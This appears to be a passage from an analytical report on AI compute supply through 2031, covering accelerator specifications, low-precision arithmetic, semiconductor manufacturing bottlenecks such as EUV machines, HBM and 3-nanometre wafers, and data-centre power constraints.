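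Cancelling the four-die chip would affect world supply less than it seems. Two chips with two dies each use about as much silicon as one with four, and SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to make up the difference by selling more of its existing racks. The cancellation would mainly affect models that need very large groups of tightly linked chips. Nvidia plans the following generation, Feynman, for 2028, but has not published its speed or memory, which a forecaster would need.

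The table compares the main chips at 8 bits without compression. Figures for Nvidia's competitors come from their own announcements, and a dash means there is no firm figure.

| Chip | Status | H100e per chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Chip power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | Shipping | 2.5 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,200 W |
| Nvidia Rubin | Shipping | 8.8 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 1,800–2,300 W (reported) |
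| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | Announced for 2027 | – | – | – | – |
| Nvidia Feynman | Announced for 2028 | – | – | – | – |
| Google TPU v7 | Shipping | 2.3 | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s | 960 W |
| Amazon Trainium3 | Shipping | 1.3 | 144 GB | 4.9 TB/s | – |
| AMD MI355X | Shipping | 2.5 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,400 W |
| AMD MI455X | Scheduled for late 2026 | 10 | 432 GB | 19.6 TB/s | – |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Scheduled for late 2026 | 0.5 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | – |
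| Huawei Ascend 960 | Scheduled for late 2027 | 1.0 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | – |
| Huawei Ascend 970 | Scheduled for late 2028 | 2.0 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s | – |

AMD's MI455X would match Rubin on paper and have 50% more memory, in a rack that also links 72 chips. AMD plans a successor, the MI500 series, for 2027. SemiAnalysis says the MI500 series and Google's TPU 8i could overtake Rubin Ultra in the number of chips linked together. Amazon has announced Trainium4 and promises that it will be at least three times as fast as Trainium3 at 8-bit calculations.

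If Huawei keeps to the schedule it published in September 2025, its best chip at the end of 2028 will be slower than the B200, which Nvidia was already selling in quantity in 2025. (The older Ascend 910C has a higher H100e figure than the 950DT, but its 8-bit speed is for whole numbers only.) Huawei plans to make up for slower chips by linking more of them. Its planned Atlas 950 system joins 8,192 chips, or about 4,100 H100e, compared with roughly 630 H100e in a Rubin rack. This can work for a single large machine, but it takes far more silicon and electricity.

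### Performance per watt and per dollar

Epoch AI's hardware records show that the energy efficiency of leading chips has improved about 40% a year, and performance per dollar about 30%. Both rates are for chips compared in the same number format. Headline figures usually compare chips in different formats, which changes the result substantially. Every row below compares the H100 with Rubin over four years.

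| Comparison | Gain in speed | Gain per year | Gain per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit with 16-bit | 4x | 1.4x | 1.2x to 1.6x |
| 8-bit with 8-bit | 8.75x | 1.7x | 2.7x to 3.4x |
| 8-bit with dense 4-bit | 17.5x | 2.0x | 5x to 7x |
| 8-bit with compressed 4-bit | 25x | 2.2x | 8x to 10x |
| 16-bit with compressed 4-bit | 50x | 2.7x | 15x to 19x |

The per-watt figures are ranges because two power levels have been reported for Rubin. A 40% annual improvement would give 3.8x in four years, so at 8 bits Rubin is somewhat below the trend. At 16 bits it is hardly more efficient than the H100.

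A developer who has switched to 4-bit arithmetic without losing quality does get the gains in the lower rows, but only once. Extending them to 2031 would assume that the same switch can happen again.

At 8 bits, Rubin's rated power is 205 to 265 watts per H100e. To account for cooling and other equipment, we can multiply the lower figure by 2 and the higher one by 2.5, which gives 410 to 660 watts. AI 2027 assumes 550 watts for 2027, near the middle of that range, so its efficiency assumption has been about right so far.

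Cost is harder to estimate because Nvidia does not publish chip prices. H100s sold for $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024. A 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar over the four years would imply a Rubin price of about $76,000 to $98,000 if buyers value 8-bit speed, or $35,000 to $45,000 if they value 16-bit speed.

Chip prices also depend on profit margins. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, so production costs made up only about a quarter of its revenue. If competition cut the margin to 50% and costs stayed the same, prices would fall by about half, and performance per dollar would about double without any technical progress. For now, the pressure on prices is upward. Shilov reported that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the fiscal year that begins in early 2027.

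### Is there anything left below 4 bits?

Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers doubled speed twice. Only two more halvings are possible, to 2 bits and then to 1, and each brings a smaller gain than the last. In Nvidia's 4-bit format, every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale factor that restores some of the lost range, so each number takes up 4.5 bits. With the same scheme, a 2-bit number would take up 2.5 bits. That would reduce memory traffic by 1.8x instead of 2x and leave only four possible values for each number.

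Training is harder at low precision because it depends on many tiny adjustments that coarse numbers round away. In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) found that lowering precision has an effect like removing weights from the model, and estimated that 7 to 8 bits was the most compute-efficient choice for training. Nvidia has since trained a model with 12 billion weights mostly in 4-bit arithmetic and got results close to those of an 8-bit run.

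Inference has more room to reduce precision. In 2024, Microsoft researchers built language models whose weights take only three values (−1, 0 and 1). The models matched ordinary ones at about 3 billion weights, but they still used 8-bit numbers for the data flowing through the network. Today's accelerators have no special circuits for three-valued weights, so most of the benefit on existing chips is in memory. None of the speeds announced for the chips above relies on a format below 4 bits, and a forecast to 2031 should not assume another fourfold gain from lower precision.

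### Chips built for inference

Inference first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then produces the answer token by token, which takes a lot of memory traffic. Designers can build separate hardware for each stage. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of chips for the second stage that Nvidia added to the Rubin platform in March 2026 to work alongside the 72-chip rack. These chips keep the model's weights in on-chip memory, which is extremely fast but holds only a few hundred megabytes per chip, so running a large model takes hundreds of chips.

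Another rack in the same platform stores the model's intermediate results from long conversations, so the GPUs don't have to recompute them. Nvidia claims this increases inference throughput by up to five times. Google has also split its eighth TPU generation into two chips, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference.

AI 2027 forecast a wave of specialised chips only in 2027, so they have come a little early. The H100e count ignores memory, so it will become less useful for estimating how much inference the hardware can do as more of the world's chips are specialised.

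### AI in chip design

AI already helps design chips, but the measured gains are small. Google's AlphaChip, which arranges blocks of circuitry on a die, shortened the wiring in the sixth TPU generation by about 6% compared with human experts' layouts. Shorter wires reduce power use and delay somewhat, but much less than a new manufacturing process does. Nvidia used a similar method to design small arithmetic circuits, some 25% smaller than those designed by standard software. The H100 contains nearly 13,000 of these circuits, but they occupy only part of the chip, so the whole chip shrinks by far less than 25%.

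AI 2027 also projects a modest gain from automated design in 2027, with the average chip 9% above the normal trend. Faster design could shorten the time between generations, but a finished design still has to go through months of manufacturing.

### Optical, analogue and brain-inspired processors

Some researchers hope to replace digital arithmetic altogether with analogue circuits. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) explains why this could use much less energy. Switching one modern transistor takes 30 to 50 attojoules (an attojoule is 10⁻¹⁸ joules). A digital multiplication and addition takes 2,000 to 170,000 times as much, because it involves thousands of switchings and the wiring between them. Fetching a number from memory can take far more energy still. An analogue circuit can store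 a weight as an electrical charge and do the same calculation with a few charge transfers.

Mamaluy and colleagues set a target of 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation (a femtojoule is 1,000 attojoules), which they say is 100 to 10,000 times below today's accelerators. Their estimate for today's accelerators looks too high for current AI chips. An H100 running at full speed uses about 350 femtojoules per 8-bit operation. If it runs at 40% of full speed and cooling and servers double the power, the figure is about 1,750. The same calculation for Rubin gives 500 to 650, so the target is only about 5 to 650 times lower than chips now on sale. They acknowledge that reaching it with analogue circuits would also require new kinds of transistor.

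The analogue and optical machines built so far are small. IBM's analogue research chip of 2023 has 35 million memory cells, and a speech-recognition model with 45 million weights needed five such chips. The chip achieved up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt, more than Rubin's 8 to 10 trillion at 8 bits, but on a model thousands of times smaller than today's largest. In 2025 the American company Lightmatter demonstrated an optical processor that ran standard image and language models at 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts. An H100 is roughly 15 times as fast and does more operations per watt.

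Brain-inspired chips save energy by computing only when a signal arrives, which suits them to sparse, irregular signals. Intel's Hala Point, the largest such system when it was installed at Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, has 1,152 chips and draws up to 2,600 watts. Large language models mostly perform dense multiplication, and Mamaluy and colleagues conclude that GPUs and TPUs still have better throughput and software for that work.

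Optical technology is much closer to wide use for moving data than for computing. The Rubin platform's Ethernet switch already has optical connections built into its package, and SemiAnalysis expects the same for the faster links between GPUs with Feynman. AI 2027's efficiency trend is based on TSMC's conventional processes, and none of the supply projections to 2031 described above depends on optical, analogue or brain-inspired processors.

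## How many AI chips can be manufactured?

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips but rely on other companies to make them. Each step of manufacturing expands at its own speed, and even a relatively cheap step can limit how many chips are made.

### From the lithography machine to the server

ASML's lithography machines print the finest chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A laser hits droplets of tin to produce the light, and mirrors focus it on a stencil of the design and then on a silicon wafer. A machine costs $300 million to $400 million, according to Patel in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. ASML assembles it in the Netherlands, takes it apart for the flight and rebuilds it at the customer's factory, which takes many months. The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reported that the company wants to cut build and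 test time from 22 weeks to 15 or 16. By July 2026, customers had booked nearly all EUV output through 2027, Euronext reported, so new customers still face a long wait.

Factories use these machines to make logic wafers, which contain the processors. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced logic. A wafer on its 3-nanometre process goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, 20 of them with EUV. Patel estimates that a new factory takes two to three years to build.

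SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM by stacking layers of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. They can convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM without waiting for a new factory, but each conversion reduces the supply of ordinary memory.

The next step is advanced packaging, which is much simpler than making the wafers. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), places the processor dies and the HBM side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to Chen (2026), *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. Finally, assemblers mount the finished units on circuit boards and build them into servers.

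| Step | Main makers | Time needed to expand |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | 22 weeks to build one, plus months to install it; output through 2027 nearly all booked |
| Logic wafers | TSMC | Two to three years for a new factory |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Two to three years for a new factory, less for a converted DRAM line |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with help from Amkor and ASE | Seven to nine months or more for equipment |
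| Servers in a working data centre | Many companies | Under a year for the building, in Patel's estimate |

### How much of each component AI uses

Epoch AI estimates how much of the world's supply of each component goes to the four largest designers of AI chips: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. The basic calculation is:

share of supply = (chips made × component needed per chip, including waste) ÷ world supply of the component

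The number of chips comes from Epoch AI's sales database. Factories use the components weeks before a chip is sold, so Epoch AI dates the use of logic to 10 weeks before the sale, and of packaging and HBM to 8 weeks before. It then adds chips that were still in stock or that export rules had made unsaleable.

Estimating world supply requires a different method for each component. For logic, Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer. TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025, or about 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. Dividing that number by TSMC's 90% share gives about 445,000 wafers worldwide. For packaging, Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates of TSMC's monthly capacity. It measures HBM supply in dollars, using the memory makers' revenue and market shares.

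Epoch AI first estimated that in 2025 the four designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Its more detailed dataset gives slightly lower figures:

| Component | Four designers' share, 2025 | Nvidia's share, 2025 | Four designers' spending, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 90% | 69% | $31.5 billion |
| Advanced packaging | 87% | 59% | $8.3 billion |
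| Advanced logic (3 and 5 nm) | 10% | 7% | $7.0 billion |

The estimated logic share fell from 12% to 10% largely because the first estimate assumed a delay of 16 weeks instead of 10, which matched the chips with an earlier period when TSMC was making fewer wafers. Outside estimates mostly agree with the newer figures. JP Morgan's count of AMD's packaging wafers is within 6% of Epoch AI's, and the research firm TrendForce puts Nvidia's share of HBM at 68%. The estimates differ most for Google, where JP Morgan's figure is 19% higher, possibly because it includes other customers of Google's partner Broadcom.

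### How the shortage moved to 3-nanometre wafers

Packaging was the first limit. The four designers used 98% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded that capacity quickly, and the designers' share fell to around 85% for the rest of 2025.

By then HBM had become scarce. The four designers' share of it rose from about two thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. Newer chips carry much more memory, with 288 gigabytes in Nvidia's B300 against 80 in the H100. American export controls cut off Chinese buyers, who had stockpiled an estimated 7 million stacks from Samsung in December 2024, just before the rules took effect. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) says customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even for its EUV machines.

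Logic was easier to get, because AI companies could outbid the makers of phones and computers for existing output. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project thought it very unlikely that wafers would limit AI chip production within three years. Eleven months later, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, named TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers as one of the biggest constraints, with memory close behind.

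The main cause was the move of AI chips from TSMC's 5-nanometre process family to its 3-nanometre family. Most AI chips sold in 2025 came from the 5-nanometre family, which produced about 2.4 million wafers worldwide that year. The 3-nanometre family produced about 1.4 million, mostly for phones and computers, and Apple probably used more of them than Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD combined. In 2026 the main AI chips came to depend on this smaller supply. Nvidia was moving from Blackwell to Rubin, Amazon was starting Trainium3, and Google was greatly increasing its orders for the TPU v7. AMD had already switched. The CPUs and network chips in Nvidia's new racks also use 3-nanometre wafers.

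Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These shares are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 10%, which covers both processes and counts only the accelerators. Wafers could be scarce on the one process that the new chips needed, even though the low overall share had made them look plentiful.

TSMC could not respond quickly to demand. Its capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, almost three years after the AI boom began, and it had run out of cleanroom space for new equipment. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run its 3-nanometre lines above their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, but still fall short of demand for two years.

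Phone makers could free up some wafers if high memory prices hurt their sales. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers planned for phones in 2026 would make about 700,000 Rubin chips. That is roughly 6 million H100e, or nearly half of all the AI compute sold in 2025. But those chips would also need packaging and memory, and memory is also in short supply.

### What HBM does to ordinary memory

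HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, so a memory maker that switches a wafer to HBM loses about three bits of ordinary DRAM for every bit of HBM it gains. Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses.

Memory prices have risen sharply as a result. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reported an estimate from the research firm Counterpoint that DRAM revenue rose 369% in a year, to nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose about 4%. This implies that the average price per unit of memory rose to about 4.5 times its level a year earlier (4.69 ÷ 1.04). In the United States, a 32-gigabyte memory kit for a home computer cost about $675 on average in late November, according to *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026).

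High prices for ordinary memory also make HBM harder to get. Memory makers had a reason to convert their lines to HBM when it was much more profitable, but by March 2026 ordinary memory earned similar or better margins. Chiam and colleagues therefore expected HBM buyers to have to pay more for 2027. TrendForce has since forecast $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for HBM4 that year, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At those prices, the 288 gigabytes in one Rubin would cost about $6,900 to $12,700. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that all the components in an H200 cost $3,480.

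Weaker sales of phones and computers would free some memory production for AI chips. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% fall in consumer shipments would free enough production lines to make 20% to 27% of the HBM demanded in 2026. The memory those lines now make equals nearly 80% of that demand in bits, but HBM needs more wafers per bit. They expected shipments to fall by only 10% to 15%.

Rising memory prices also make forecasts based on spending less reliable. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) projected in August that memory would account for 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total spending rose 50% in 2027. On those figures, spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9% in 2027 (1.5 × 0.32 ÷ 0.53 = 0.91). The 68% is probably too high, because the companies plan to add more chips and buildings, and forecasters cut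 their spending estimates in November. But even a much smaller rise in memory's share would mean each extra dollar buys less compute than in 2025.

### Plans for 2027 and 2028

The table shows the main public indicators of capacity for the next two years.

| Indicator | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS capacity, wafers a month | 130,000 at year's end | 200,000 to 260,000 | 260,000 |
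| AI's share of 3-nanometre wafers | Just under 60% | 86% | – |
| Ordinary DRAM prices | Up 10% to 15% in the last quarter | Up 8% to 31% over the year | Falling |
| ASML's annual capacity for standard EUV machines | 65 | 85 | 110 or more |

Packaging is growing fastest. TSMC originally planned 110,000 CoWoS wafers a month for the end of 2026 but passed 130,000, according to Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), which relays reports from equipment makers. TSMC's target for 2027 is at least 200,000, and optimists expect up to 260,000 by the end of that year. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives 260,000 as the plan for 2028. Capacity would grow by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in 2027 based on Eastmoney's figures, or about 1.4 a year through 2028 based on AsiaAI.FYI's.

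Reports differ on how scarce packaging still is. In March, Chiam and colleagues described it as tight but easing. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reported that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called it "extremely tight" in July. Both could be right, because TSMC has little reason to build more packaging capacity than its supply of wafers can fill. Packaging can then be fully used even when wafer supply is what limits total chip output. Chip designers also have alternatives, including outside packaging companies and Intel's competing technology, EMIB.

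Prices are the best available guide to HBM supply. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. TrendForce forecasts that ordinary DRAM prices will rise more slowly during 2027 and fall in 2028, which would be consistent with new factories opening around then. Industry sources cited in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) are more pessimistic, and expect the leading makers' DRAM supply to shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters. If that happened, prices would probably rise faster than TrendForce expects.

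For logic, most of the growth in 2027 comes from displacing other customers. Raising AI's share of TSMC's 3-nanometre output from just under 60% to 86% gives it almost 1.5 times as many wafers, even if total output doesn't grow. A shift this large can't happen again, because at most 14% of output would be left to take.

Wafer supply can also be measured in gigawatts of data-centre capacity. Patel estimates that filling one gigawatt with Rubin chips takes about 55,000 3-nanometre wafers. At the late-2025 rate, the world makes about 1.8 million of these wafers a year, and 86% of them would be enough for 28 GW. AI 2027's forecast implies about 33 GW of new capacity in 2027, including cooling. To supply this, TSMC would need to expand 3-nanometre output by about 20% in two years, which looks achievable. Chips made on other processes would reduce the expansion needed.

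After 2027, growth depends on new factories and on the newer 2-nanometre process. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that 2-nanometre capacity was already short too. AI 2027 was wrong about when wafers would run short, but its reason for expecting slower growth after 2027 still holds.

### The EUV ceiling

New factories need EUV machines, and Patel expects these to become the main limit by 2028 or 2029. The number of machines needed for a gigawatt of AI compute is:

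machines per GW = EUV passes per GW ÷ (wafers per hour × hours in a year × share of time running)

A pass is one exposure of a whole wafer. The 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres need 20 passes each, for a total of 1.1 million passes. Patel adds about 6,000 wafers at 5 nanometres and 170,000 memory wafers, which bring the total to roughly 2 million passes. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it makes about 590,000 passes a year. Completing all the passes in a year therefore takes 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds up to 3.5.

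These machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished gigawatt of data centre costs about $50 billion, so AI companies could easily afford more machines. ASML's supply chain limits how many can be made. It includes specialised companies such as Zeiss, which makes the mirrors. Zeiss relies on a small number of highly trained people and cannot expand quickly.

Patel expects about 700 EUV machines to be in use by the end of 2030. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, they could make 200 GW of AI compute a year if they made nothing else. *Europe 2031* uses this to estimate that the world's fleet, with about 700 machines by 2031, could in theory make a total of 780 to 870 GW from 2026 onwards. Since phones, computers and other chips also need EUV, the scenario assumes that AI might get half of that output, or 390 to 430 GW.

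The 780 to 870 GW corresponds to an average of 455 to 508 machines working for six years. The table shows how the ceiling changes with the number of machines per gigawatt if the fleet stays the same size.

| Machines per GW | What could cause it | Ceiling, 2026–2031 | Half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Machines handle 100 wafers an hour | 1,090–1,220 GW | 550–610 GW |
| 3.5 | Patel's estimate | 780–870 GW | 390–430 GW |
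| 4.1 | Each GW needs half as many memory wafers again | 670–740 GW | 330–370 GW |
| 5 | Machines handle 50 wafers an hour | 550–610 GW | 270–300 GW |

*Europe 2031* projects a total of 373 GW in 2031. About 30 GW already existed at the start of 2026, so EUV machines would have to produce chips for the other 343 GW or so. If half of EUV output goes to AI, this is possible as long as each gigawatt requires no more than about 4.0 to 4.4 machines. Patel's figure is below that limit, but the margin would be small if future chips carry far more memory. ASML keeps making its machines faster, which would reduce the number needed per gigawatt, and Patel's figure leaves out those gains.

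The gigawatt in Patel's estimate probably includes most power overheads. Chiam and colleagues' phone example implies about 6.4 Rubin chips per wafer, so 55,000 wafers would yield about 350,000 chips, or 2.8 kilowatts per chip. Each chip reportedly draws 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, so the remainder must cover at least the other parts of the server. If the gigawatt excludes cooling, the ceiling in facility power is somewhat higher than the table shows.

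ASML has also raised its plans since Patel made the estimate. Patel assumed 70 new machines in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030. In July 2026, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 standard EUV machines that year, planned to raise capacity by 30% for 2027 and was studying another 30% increase for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* calculates that this would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. With both increases, ASML would reach the rate Patel assumed for 2030 about two years early.

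The next table starts with a fleet of 275 machines, the middle of Patel's range, at the beginning of 2026. It then applies ASML's plan and assumes that output stays at 110 machines a year after 2028. The ceiling is the AI compute that each year's average fleet could make, at 3.5 machines per gigawatt. The last two columns show the yearly additions in the two earlier illustrative growth paths, which end at about 370 and 710 GW.

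| Year | Machines added | Fleet at year's end | Ceiling if all made AI chips | Early slowdown | Even slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 340 | 88 GW | 36 GW | 36 GW |
| 2027 | 85 | 425 | 109 GW | 50 GW | 67 GW |
| 2028 | 110 | 535 | 137 GW | 57 GW | 108 GW |
| 2029 | 110 | 645 | 169 GW | 61 GW | 153 GW |
| 2030 | 110 | 755 | 200 GW | 63 GW | 173 GW |
| 2031 | 110 | 865 | 231 GW | 74 GW | 141 GW |

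The path with the even slowdown would take about 90% of the world's EUV capacity in 2029 and 2030, leaving almost nothing for phones, computers and ordinary servers. That path is not realistic without much faster machines. The path with the early slowdown would peak at 46% of capacity in 2027 and fall to about a third by 2030.

If half of the EUV machines' output went to AI chips every year, the machines could supply about 470 GW by the end of 2031, bringing the world total to about 500 GW. *Europe 2031* names EUV as the main reason growth slows to 1.25x a year, but if EUV were the only limit, ASML's newer plans would allow more compute than the scenario projects. Shortages of memory, factory space or electricity would have to explain the rest of the slowdown.

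ASML may expand further. In October it said that its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand and that it was looking for ways to exceed the 30% increase for 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). It began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Every ten extra machines delivered in 2028 could make about 10 GW of AI compute by the end of 2031 if chipmakers have factories ready for them.

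Chipmakers could also return to older 7-nanometre lines, which can work without EUV. Patel thinks this could happen if demand becomes extreme enough, but expects it to remain limited. Designers could bring some recent improvements to the older process, such as short number formats and larger packages. Each chip would still have less computing power, so running a model would take more chips and more time moving data between them.

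## Can electricity, data centres and finance keep pace?

A finished chip adds to AI compute supply only once it is installed in a building with electricity and cooling. Builders can put up a data centre faster than utilities can run a power line to it, so a project's timetable depends largely on where its electricity comes from.

### What a gigawatt site needs

Most developers want a connection to the grid. The grid operator first studies whether the network can carry the extra load. A site that draws a gigawatt often needs a new substation and high-voltage lines. Transformers then lower the voltage for the equipment inside. Most of the times below come from the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (April 2026). The times for buildings and power lines come from Epoch AI and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Data centers and AI*.

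| What the site needs | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Data centre | Under two years for the largest sites, two to three years more generally |
| Transformers | Two to three years |
| New power line or substation | About twice as long as the data centre |
| Gas turbines for on-site power | About five years |
| Grid connection | As long as five to ten years in many places |

Developers can work on several of these at once. They can also avoid the longest waits by choosing places where the network has spare capacity, or by ordering transformers before they have a permit.

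Queues for grid connections have become very long, but they are a poor guide to what companies will build. In Texas, requests from large users, mostly data centres, rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026. The state's record demand is 85 GW. Many grid operators now ask applicants for larger deposits and proof that they are ready to build. Some offer a quicker connection to applicants that agree to use less power when the grid is under strain.

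Other developers plan to generate their own electricity, usually from natural gas. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, put the American pipeline of such projects at 47 GW. Satellite images indicate that about a fifth of the projects have begun clearing land or building. On-site plants need spare capacity because they have no grid to draw on when a turbine fails. The IEA estimates that they need 30% to 70% more capacity than the demand they meet, so a one-gigawatt site needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generators.

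Gas turbines also respond too slowly for AI work. Thousands of chips can start or finish a training step together, so power demand can change suddenly. In one block of a data centre, it rose from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A typical small turbine takes about five minutes to start up and reach full output. Batteries have to cover the difference, and the IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of them by 2030, up from about 5 GW in 2025.

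The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas plants worldwide by 2030, enough for 9 to 20 GW of data-centre demand. Limited turbine supply is one reason the figure is not higher. The leading makers can produce 50 to 60 GW a year for all their customers, and orders rose 70% in 2025. Small nuclear reactors will contribute even less by 2031. Data-centre companies had agreements linked to 45 GW of these reactors at the end of 2025, but the agency does not expect the first to run until around 2030.

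Cooling systems take less time to procure but are hard to change later. A rack of AI servers about the size of a large refrigerator can give off as much heat as 30 gas boilers. The best large sites use 10% to 20% more power than their computing equipment alone, while older ones use 50% to 70% more, and the choice of cooling system largely fixes this overhead when the site is built. On a one-gigawatt connection, an overhead of 20% rather than 60% leaves 833 MW for computing instead of 625 MW, a third more.

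Labour has no standard lead time. *Datacenters 2027*, from SemiAnalysis (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026), acknowledges that builders complain of workers who do not turn up and suppliers who deliver late. Prefabricated modules can move some of the work from the site to a factory.

### From gigawatts to computing power

The number of H100e that a site can run depends on the chips and on the power used by everything around them:

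H100e per gigawatt = 1 billion watts ÷ (chip watts per H100e × ratio of facility power to chip power)

The table uses Epoch AI's ratio of 2 to 2.5.

| Chip | Chip watts per H100e | Facility watts per H100e | H100e per gigawatt of facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 700 | 1,400–1,750 | 0.57–0.71 million |
| Nvidia B200 | 475 | 950–1,190 | 0.84–1.05 million |
| Google TPU v7 | 410 | 820–1,030 | 0.98–1.2 million |
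| Nvidia Rubin | 205–265 | 410–660 | 1.5–2.4 million |

Colossus 2 has 1,246 MW of IT power, or about 1,740 MW in total with Epoch AI's usual multiplier of 1.4 for cooling and other overheads. Its 1.475 million H100e therefore come to about 850,000 per gigawatt, at the low end of the range for the B200.

Computing power can therefore grow even where electricity is short. An owner who replaced H100s with Rubin chips could roughly triple a site's 8-bit computing power on the same grid connection, provided the building could cool the denser racks. But a shortage of electricity still limits new sites, and the supply of Rubin chips is limited too.

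### The main power projections

Power projections differ in which data centres they cover. Some give capacity in gigawatts, while others give annual electricity use in terawatt-hours (TWh). One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours.

| Projection | Date | Scope | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, central case | April 2026 | All data centres, worldwide | 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 in 2025 |
| IEA, central case | April 2026 | AI-focused data centres, worldwide | About 465 TWh in 2030 |
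| IEA, stated policies | November 2026 | All data centres, worldwide | About 1,000 TWh in 2030 |
| BloombergNEF | July 2026 | All data centres, United States | 194 GW by 2035 |

The April figures are the IEA's own. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reported the November figure from the agency's annual World Energy Outlook. According to O'Sullivan, the agency also expects in that outlook 120 GW of new data-centre capacity by the end of the decade, more than three quarters of it for AI servers. The agency counts 93 large "AI factories" already under construction, and their roughly 50 GW would equal Great Britain's peak demand.

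Comparing the IEA's electricity figures with forecasts in gigawatts requires an estimate of how much of their grid capacity data centres use. One gigawatt drawn continuously for a year is 8.76 TWh. In one American study, hyperscalers' sites drew 75% of their grid capacity on average, or about 6.6 TWh a year per gigawatt. At that rate, the IEA's figure of 465 TWh for AI-focused data centres in 2030 corresponds to about 71 GW of grid capacity, including cooling.

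*Europe 2031* projects far more. On the early-slowdown path that ends near its total, AI capacity averages about 265 GW during 2030. The two forecasts start from similar levels in 2025, so nearly all of the gap comes from growth. The IEA projects that AI data centres' electricity use will slightly more than triple in five years, or grow about 1.25x a year. Capacity growth on the early-slowdown path does not slow to that rate until 2031.

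Part of this gap may come from the conversion. If the 120 GW of new capacity in the November outlook ran at 75%, it would use about 790 TWh a year, but the IEA's total rises by only about 515 TWh. That implies the new capacity runs at about half on average, perhaps because owners fill new sites gradually and ask for larger grid connections than they need at first. But a gap remains when capacity is compared directly. The outlook adds at least 90 GW for AI to the roughly 30 GW that existed at the start of 2026, and the resulting 120 GW is only about 40% of the early-slowdown total for 2030.

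In April, the IEA considered raising its central case because of the investment boom, but decided against it because grid connections, turbines and memory were in short supply. It sees more room for surprise after 2030, when new factories and power lines should ease those shortages. BloombergNEF has raised its forecast sharply. *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026) reported that BloombergNEF's July forecast of 194 GW for 2035 was 83% above the 106 GW it had published seven months earlier. That December figure was 36% higher than the one from April 2025, so the forecast grew to about 2.5 times its original level in 15 months. Because the forecast changes so quickly, it is better evidence of how many projects companies have announced than of how much power they will use in 2035.

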